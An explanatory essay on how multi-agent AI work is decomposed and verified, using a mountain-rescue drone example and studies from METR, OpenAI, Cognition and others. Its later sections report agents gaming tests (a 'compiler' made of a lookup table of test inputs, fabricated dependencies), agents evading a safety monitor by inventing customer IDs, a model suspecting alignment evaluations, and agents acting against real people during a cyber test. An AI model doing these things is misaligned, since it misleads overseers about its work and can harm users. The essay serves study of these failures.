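*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which a lead agent may delegate a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps splitting the subtask until each piece can be verified by an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof. For example, the agent would have to split "make the drone's software safe"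 into requirements such as "return an error if the battery reading is below zero", which a unit test can check.

Each piece then gets a subtask contract, a written statement of the goal, limits and acceptance check that one agent gives another. Tomašev and colleagues want the contract to state the subagent's role, the resources it may use, how often it must report, and what proof of ability it needs. They also want it to protect the subagent, with terms for cancellation and for renegotiation when circumstances change. Short, routine, low-stakes tasks can go without a contract because writing one would take more work than the task.

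One concern when AI agents delegate tasks is what management theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that someone carries out without question. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, each may pass on a slightly misunderstood request because nothing in it breaks a rule. One proposal is to have agents stop and question an unclear request even when it looks harmless, but this is a design presented without an experiment.

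Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*. In their system, VeriMAP, a planner splits the task, names every input and output, and writes checks for each subtask, either as short Python programs or as plain-language instructions. Each subtask must pass all its checks. If it fails, the subagent receives the reason and gets up to three tries, after which the planner writes a new plan. The planner was GPT-4.1, the subagents were the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, and the single agent was GPT-4.1 with the same tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

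| Task | One agent | Team without checks | Team with a general checker | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions spanning several articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Short programs | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Hard programming | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| School math | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad math | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

The team without checks scored lower than the single agent on every task. The general checker had only the subtask's instructions to judge by, and VeriMAP, with its specific checks, scored about 12 points higher on the two hardest tasks. Much of that gain came from replanning. Without it, VeriMAP's score fell to 31.1 on hard programming and 32.0 on olympiad math, so a failed check with a clear explanation seems to help the planner. But VeriMAP's lead over one strong agent on olympiad math was less than half a point.

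VeriMAP's subagents never see the original request. This keeps their work simple, but if the planner drops a clause, nobody further down can notice.

*Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) adds a way to tell whether the split itself is at fault. When an agent's output fails a check, the system decides what caused the failure. It repeats the agent's work if the agent made the mistake, reruns the earlier agent if the input was bad, and redraws that part of the plan if the task was badly designed. Redrawing the plan resembles reopening a baseline. Xu and Tai report consistent improvements over other agent teams in coding and reasoning tasks.

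*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which covers the full sequence from requirement to verification. An engineer first writes the requirements by hand, one statement at a time. Agents then generate models of the system and its behavior. One agent drafts each model, another checks it, and a third records which requirement led to which element. Because these links exist from the start, software can list everything a changed requirement affects. A conventional program, not a language model, then checks the behavior model for deadlocks, which are states the system can never leave, and the agents use any example it finds to make repairs.

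Wei and colleagues tried this on an underwater vehicle that other researchers had already modeled. A team of agents reliably produced more formally valid models than a single agent did, but whether its models also had the right meaning more often depended on the language model used. In a small test, six participants built models 10 to 15 times faster with the system than by hand. The system still leaves people to write the requirements, which is the step where the drone's camera went wrong, so a vehicle that never deadlocks could still survey the wrong stretch of seabed.

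### One clause at three levels

Suppose the mountain rescue service has decided to keep its drone in a hut at the end of a road, and its coordinator gives an AI agent this request: "Recommend the north or the east road end for the hut. Use the search records from the last ten winters. Count only searches at night or in cloud."

The lead agent splits the task between two subagents. It asks a records agent for a table of every search in the last ten winters, including where rescuers found the walker. It asks a siting agent which road end is closest to the most places in the table. The records agent divides its work among ten logbook agents, one for each winter, and asks each for the date and map position of every search.

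Each logbook agent returns as many rows as its logbook has entries, so it passes its check. The records agent finds no duplicates or gaps. The siting agent's arithmetic is correct, and it recommends the east road end, which is closest to 140 of the 200 searches.

| Searches closest to | East road end | North road end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day in clear weather | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| At night or in cloud | 15 | 45 | 60 |
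| All | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The answer should have been north, which is closest to 45 of the 60 searches that count. The lead agent left the last sentence of the request out of both briefs, much as the Mars Polar Lander programmers were never given the rule against using touchdown data too early. The subagents could not have restored the sentence because they had not seen the request, and the table they built has no column for weather.

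Now suppose the lead agent first numbers the clauses and records which subtasks serve each one.

| Clause | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend the north or the east road end | Siting agent | Siting agent |
| 2. Use the last ten winters' records | Records and logbook agents | Records and logbook agents |
| 3. Count only searches at night or in cloud | – | Records, logbook and siting agents |

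A few lines of code can find the empty cell before any subagent starts work. The lead agent also asks the coordinator why the third clause is there, and puts the answer into every contract that serves it. This is the contract for one logbook agent:

| Part of the contract | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | For each search in the 2019 logbook, give the date, the map position, and whether it took place at night or in cloud |
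| Source | Clauses 2 and 3 |
| Reason | A helicopter handles the other searches, so the drone should be close to those the helicopter can't reach |
| Limits | Use only this logbook, and don't guess at missing entries |
| Check | One row per entry, each quoting the words that show darkness or cloud |
| Ask if | An entry doesn't fit the clause but seems to fit the reason |

The wording of clause 3 excludes a search logged as "Clear afternoon, gale, helicopter grounded". An agent with only the wording would leave it out and pass its check. An agent that also has the reason in its contract can send the entry back as a question, and the coordinator can explain that "at night or in cloud" was shorthand for "when the helicopter can't fly". It's less certain that the agent would ask, since one of the failures Cemri and colleagues counted was going ahead without asking.

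The extra text adds only a few sentences to each of a dozen briefs. But as in an engineer's matrix, a filled cell doesn't show that the brief expressed the clause correctly. The lead agent should also read a few logbook entries itself and compare them with the final table, and the coordinator should see both the recommendation and the counts behind it.

### Checkable pieces and the unexamined whole

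The hut example also shows a risk of splitting a task until every piece is checkable. In the first attempt, every piece passed a precise check. Splitting the logbooks more finely would have produced more correct rows but still led to the wrong hut. An agent that is allowed to delegate only what it can verify will also tend to choose pieces that are easy to verify, such as counting rows, over those that need judgment, such as working out which searches the drone is for.

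VeriMAP's results suggest that this is a real limit. The system ran an average of 14 Python checks and 2 plain-language checks on each hard programming task. For questions spanning several articles, nearly all the checks were in plain language, and VeriMAP beat the general checker by only 0.6 points. On those same questions, it scored 10 points below the general checker with OpenAI's o3 as the planner and 14 points below with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 working alone beat all the teams it planned. Xu and colleagues suggest that when a model is already good at a task, writing a good plan may be harder than doing the task.

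*Global Coherence* (2026) studies teams in which every agent is right but the combined result is wrong. In its experiments, changing how the models ran did not remove these failures, but making some part of the system responsible for the missing information did. In the hut example, the missing information was when the helicopter can fly. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes another kind of failure, in which teams pursuing a business goal get more done than single agents but act less as people would want.

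Tomašev and colleagues have a partial answer. In their chain, B checks C's work and passes up a signed statement, and A checks both B's own work and whether B checked C properly, so the result is examined at every level. For matters of taste, they would ask a person what is wanted. They concede that people can disagree about subjective results even with a precise scoring guide, that errors may surface long after everyone has signed, and that the harm in a malicious request may appear only when its innocent-looking pieces are combined. A signed statement also covers only the contract, so the records agent in the first attempt could have truthfully signed that its table was complete.

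It is better to check the whole as well as the pieces. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the high-level goal to one of the agent teams they studied, its success rate rose by 15.6 percent, though many failures remained. Xu and Tai's system can also revise a bad plan, but only after a check has failed, and in the hut example no check failed.

Nobody can yet prove that a whole team of agents will behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that this is harder than proving it for one agent because a verification program has to consider all the agents' states in combination. Five agents with 20 possible states each can be in 3.2 million combined states. For a single agent, the time needed to check common kinds of rules grows at a manageable rate with the size of its model. For several agents running at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete,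 and every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. No procedure can determine in every case what a group of agents could bring about together if each has only partial information about the others. These are worst cases, and a team of three with a fixed order of work may be easy to check. But both of the multi-agent studies in the survey avoided the difficulty by treating the team as a single process.

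Making each step safe doesn't ensure that the whole task is completed correctly and safely. In one experiment described in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of the forbidden actions by customer service agents. But in most settings, fewer than 5 percent of the tasks were completed both correctly and safely, because the agents tried other routes, such as inventing customer identification numbers. The experiment used two fairly small models and nobody has repeated it, so Dantas and colleagues give its figures their lowest grade for certainty.

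With assume-guarantee contracts, each agent's work could be checked against its own contract, without considering every combination of states. Dantas and colleagues list such contracts between agents as a direction for research. Somebody would first have to write each contract in a formal language, and models have been poor at this. On one benchmark, 96.1 percent of the planning problems that GPT-4o wrote in such a language were well formed, but only 24.8 percent matched the meaning of the original text. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. Newer models probably do better, but if a contract is mistranslated, a program that checks an agent's work against it can pass work that doesn't meet the original requirement.

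## When AI agents pass the checks and miss the need

The most common check on AI agents' work is the software test, a small program that runs the agent's code and compares the result with the expected one. Passing such tests verifies the code, but validating it requires a person who knows what the code is for. In open-source software, where anyone can propose a change, that person is usually a maintainer, a programmer who decides which changes to merge into the project. Maintainers only stand in for the program's users, but they have to answer users' complaints and repair the code later.

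### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with human review. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests, which it couldn't see, 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong.

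The agent had still done useful work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change fit to merge, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the average task took a maintainer. These were rough guesses by METR's staff, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems from open-source projects used to compare models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged long before, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Expert judgment is therefore an imprecise measure too, and METR adjusted for this.

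If a model's changes pass the tests on 60 tasks out of 100 and maintainers would merge 24, dividing 24 by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency gives an adjusted score of 35, which is 25 points below the test score. Across the five models that METR studied, the average gap was 35 points before the adjustment and 24 after it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the problem.

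The agents had one attempt each, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

### Tests that reject good work

Some tests reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a particular function name or error message that the task never mentions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research group, had once estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

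OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The faults fell into four main groups, each of which could occur in the rescue drone's tests.

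| Fault | Effect | Equivalent for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | Rejects a correct solution over an unstated detail | A drone with detachable arms fails because the tester expects folding ones |
| Underspecified task | Test enforces a requirement that the task left out | Testers fly the drone in heavy rain, which the specification never mentions |
| Test with low coverage | Accepts an incomplete solution | Battery passes at room temperature |
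| Misleading task | Points to the wrong behavior | Specification says 2 square kilometers, but the test requires 3 |

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model can't score above 70 percent without passing some of them, and a model that scores 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from lax tests and others from models guessing what a test required, so the latest gains are hard to interpret.

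These faults came from reusing tests for a new purpose. Programmers had written many of the tests to confirm one particular change after discussing it at length with colleagues, whereas an agent gets the test result without seeing that discussion.

### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build maintainers' standards into the grading. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would not merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

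One task requires a new function to handle every warning that a program prints. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same today, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of a multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer had made this problem a blocker.

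The task's author also checks the grader by submitting a deliberately wrong solution, which should fail, and a correct but unusual one, which should pass. The grader runs any tests the agent writes on the original faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes both before and after a repair gives no evidence that the repair worked.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) put more weight on requirements that a user leaves unstated. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a neighboring part has the same bug, a thorough agent should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on the previous version. Grok 4.7's score fell from 47.6 to 28.6 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported the current best score, 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

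The share of solutions that clear every blocker is at least as high as that score, because a solution that clears them all can still lose points for style. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of the model's changes. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has kept its tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the grading.

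### Agents that aim at the test

An agent that can see its tests can pass them without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming jobs, from a small file reader to the core of an operating system. Each agent received a full specification and a set of visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another grouping rows, while a hidden test does both in one query.

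Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, agents using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 43 to 48 points lower. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The number of feature combinations grows much faster than the number of features. A program with 50 features has 1,225 pairs, so 50 tests of single features leave most of the ways the program could fail untested.

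One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. Other agents wrote features that worked alone but didn't share data, which could be honest but poor engineering. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so their gap is a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though it is a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a product's quality.

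Other studies isolate the shortcuts better. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines agents that install existing software. When a component was missing, some agents wrote a replacement, and the tests passed only because of it. If the missing component fetched weather forecasts for the rescue service, a replacement that always returned "clear" could pass the tests and send volunteers into a storm. The paper also describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification, so passing them is evidence of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants shortcuts in a test environment so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

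In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, but more rounds of work didn't reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. In the installation study, agents replaced missing components less often when told not to. The instruction has to be explicit because an agent can't learn from a test result alone which ways of passing the user would accept. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which treats test gaming as a habit that can spread between agents, compares instructions that forbid it with instructions that permit it. Under one of these instructions, the agent's only goal is to pass the grading script, so an agent that games the script is doing what it was told, and the fault lies in the request.

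### Asking the user to confirm the check

An agent can also write its own tests from the user's request, but those tests will repeat any mistake it made in interpreting the request. It can avoid some of these mistakes by showing the user concrete cases before it starts. Suppose the rescue service's coordinator asks for a program that raises an alarm when a walker is overdue.

| Case | Agent's proposed answer | Coordinator's reply |
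|---|---|---|
| Walker due at 16:00 hasn't signed in by 16:15 | Alarm | No, wait an hour |
| Walker signs in at a different hut | No alarm | Agreed |
| Walker gave no return time | No alarm | Alarm at dusk |

Each reply becomes a test. The last reply adds a requirement the coordinator hadn't thought to mention, and answering took less effort than writing a specification would have.

Microsoft researchers tested this approach in 2024 with a tool called TiCoder, which proposes tests and has the programmer accept or reject them. In a study with 15 programmers, those using the tool were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly and found the work less taxing. In a larger trial with simulated users, the share of correct programs rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. But the simulated users always gave the right answer, and the programs were short.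 A tired coordinator might approve all three rows without reading them, and confirming the proposed cases doesn't check the ones nobody proposed.

Cognition's ideal agent does nearly the opposite. It takes an informal request, infers the unstated constraints and finishes without repeated questions. The two approaches suit different kinds of information. An agent can learn a project's coding style by reading the project, so asking about it wastes the user's time. But it can't find out how long the rescuers are willing to wait for a late walker unless somebody has written it down.

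### Where the comparison with contractors fails

Like contractors, AI agents work from a document and are judged by the checks in it. But a contractor can lose money, as Boeing did when it had to pay for the KC-46's cameras. An agent can't pay for anything, so its user must bear the cost of a bad result or recover it from the company that sold the agent. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that, for the Pentagon's own software, an instruction in force since September 8 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. The instruction also requires a person to approve any AI-made change to functions that affect safety or security.

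A user can also easily give the same request to five agents and compare the results, whereas an air force could not order five tankers from five companies to see which design worked. If the results differ, the request was probably ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence that the request was clear, because agents running on the same model may misread it in the same way.

When agents work quickly, checking their work becomes the hard part. At METR's estimate of 26 minutes of repair for each change that passes its tests, 20 such changes would take one person more than eight hours. If agents produce 200 a day, reviewers have to choose which to examine. Checking a random 20 gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one bad change if a tenth of them are bad, but only an 18 percent chance if one in 100 is. Reviewers can therefore use sampling to learn that an agent often misunderstands its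 users, but they will usually miss a rare and dangerous fault. Such faults need a rule like the Pentagon's, under which a person reads every change to a critical function.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A missile can't recognize a test, and Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests only because the company had programmed them to.

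The 96 percent figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. It also matters how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so nearly all the time, it can't use the suspicion to tell tests from real jobs, and its behavior in tests may be a fair guide to its behavior in real jobs. If it rarely does, good behavior in a test is much weaker evidence.

### What an operational test of agents would need

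METR had maintainers review changes without knowing which came from an AI, which is the closest equivalent so far to independent operational testing of agents. Much of the other evidence comes from companies that sell models or agents, although OpenAI's audit undercut a benchmark the company had recommended.

Realistic test conditions are harder to arrange. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The agents had been given internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, begun watching tests as they ran and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The Navy faced the same limit when safety rules kept it from firing its antisubmarine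 rocket at a crewed submarine. Companies can also learn from agents already at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of agents used inside the company and simulations of deployment, along with the weaknesses of each method.

A test should also compare the agent with the older way of doing the job. METR made this comparison in early 2025 and found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. Models at the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own, so the slowdown was hard to predict from their scores. The trial's design is still useful, although the models are long out of date, because it counts the time people spend checking and repairing an agent's work.

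The rescue service could run its overdue-walker program for a winter alongside the volunteer who keeps the list on paper. Somebody who neither built nor sold the program would record each late alarm, each false alarm and the minutes spent dealing with them. The report should go to the coordinator who made the request, who may otherwise hear only that every test passed if the results go no further than the lead agent or the company that sold the program. The coordinator is also most likely to notice that the program handles the paper list's cases perfectly but that most lost walkers never signed the list.

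The service would have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever the agent's model changed. The Pentagon's instruction requires teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. With that record, the service would know which results came from a model it no longer uses.
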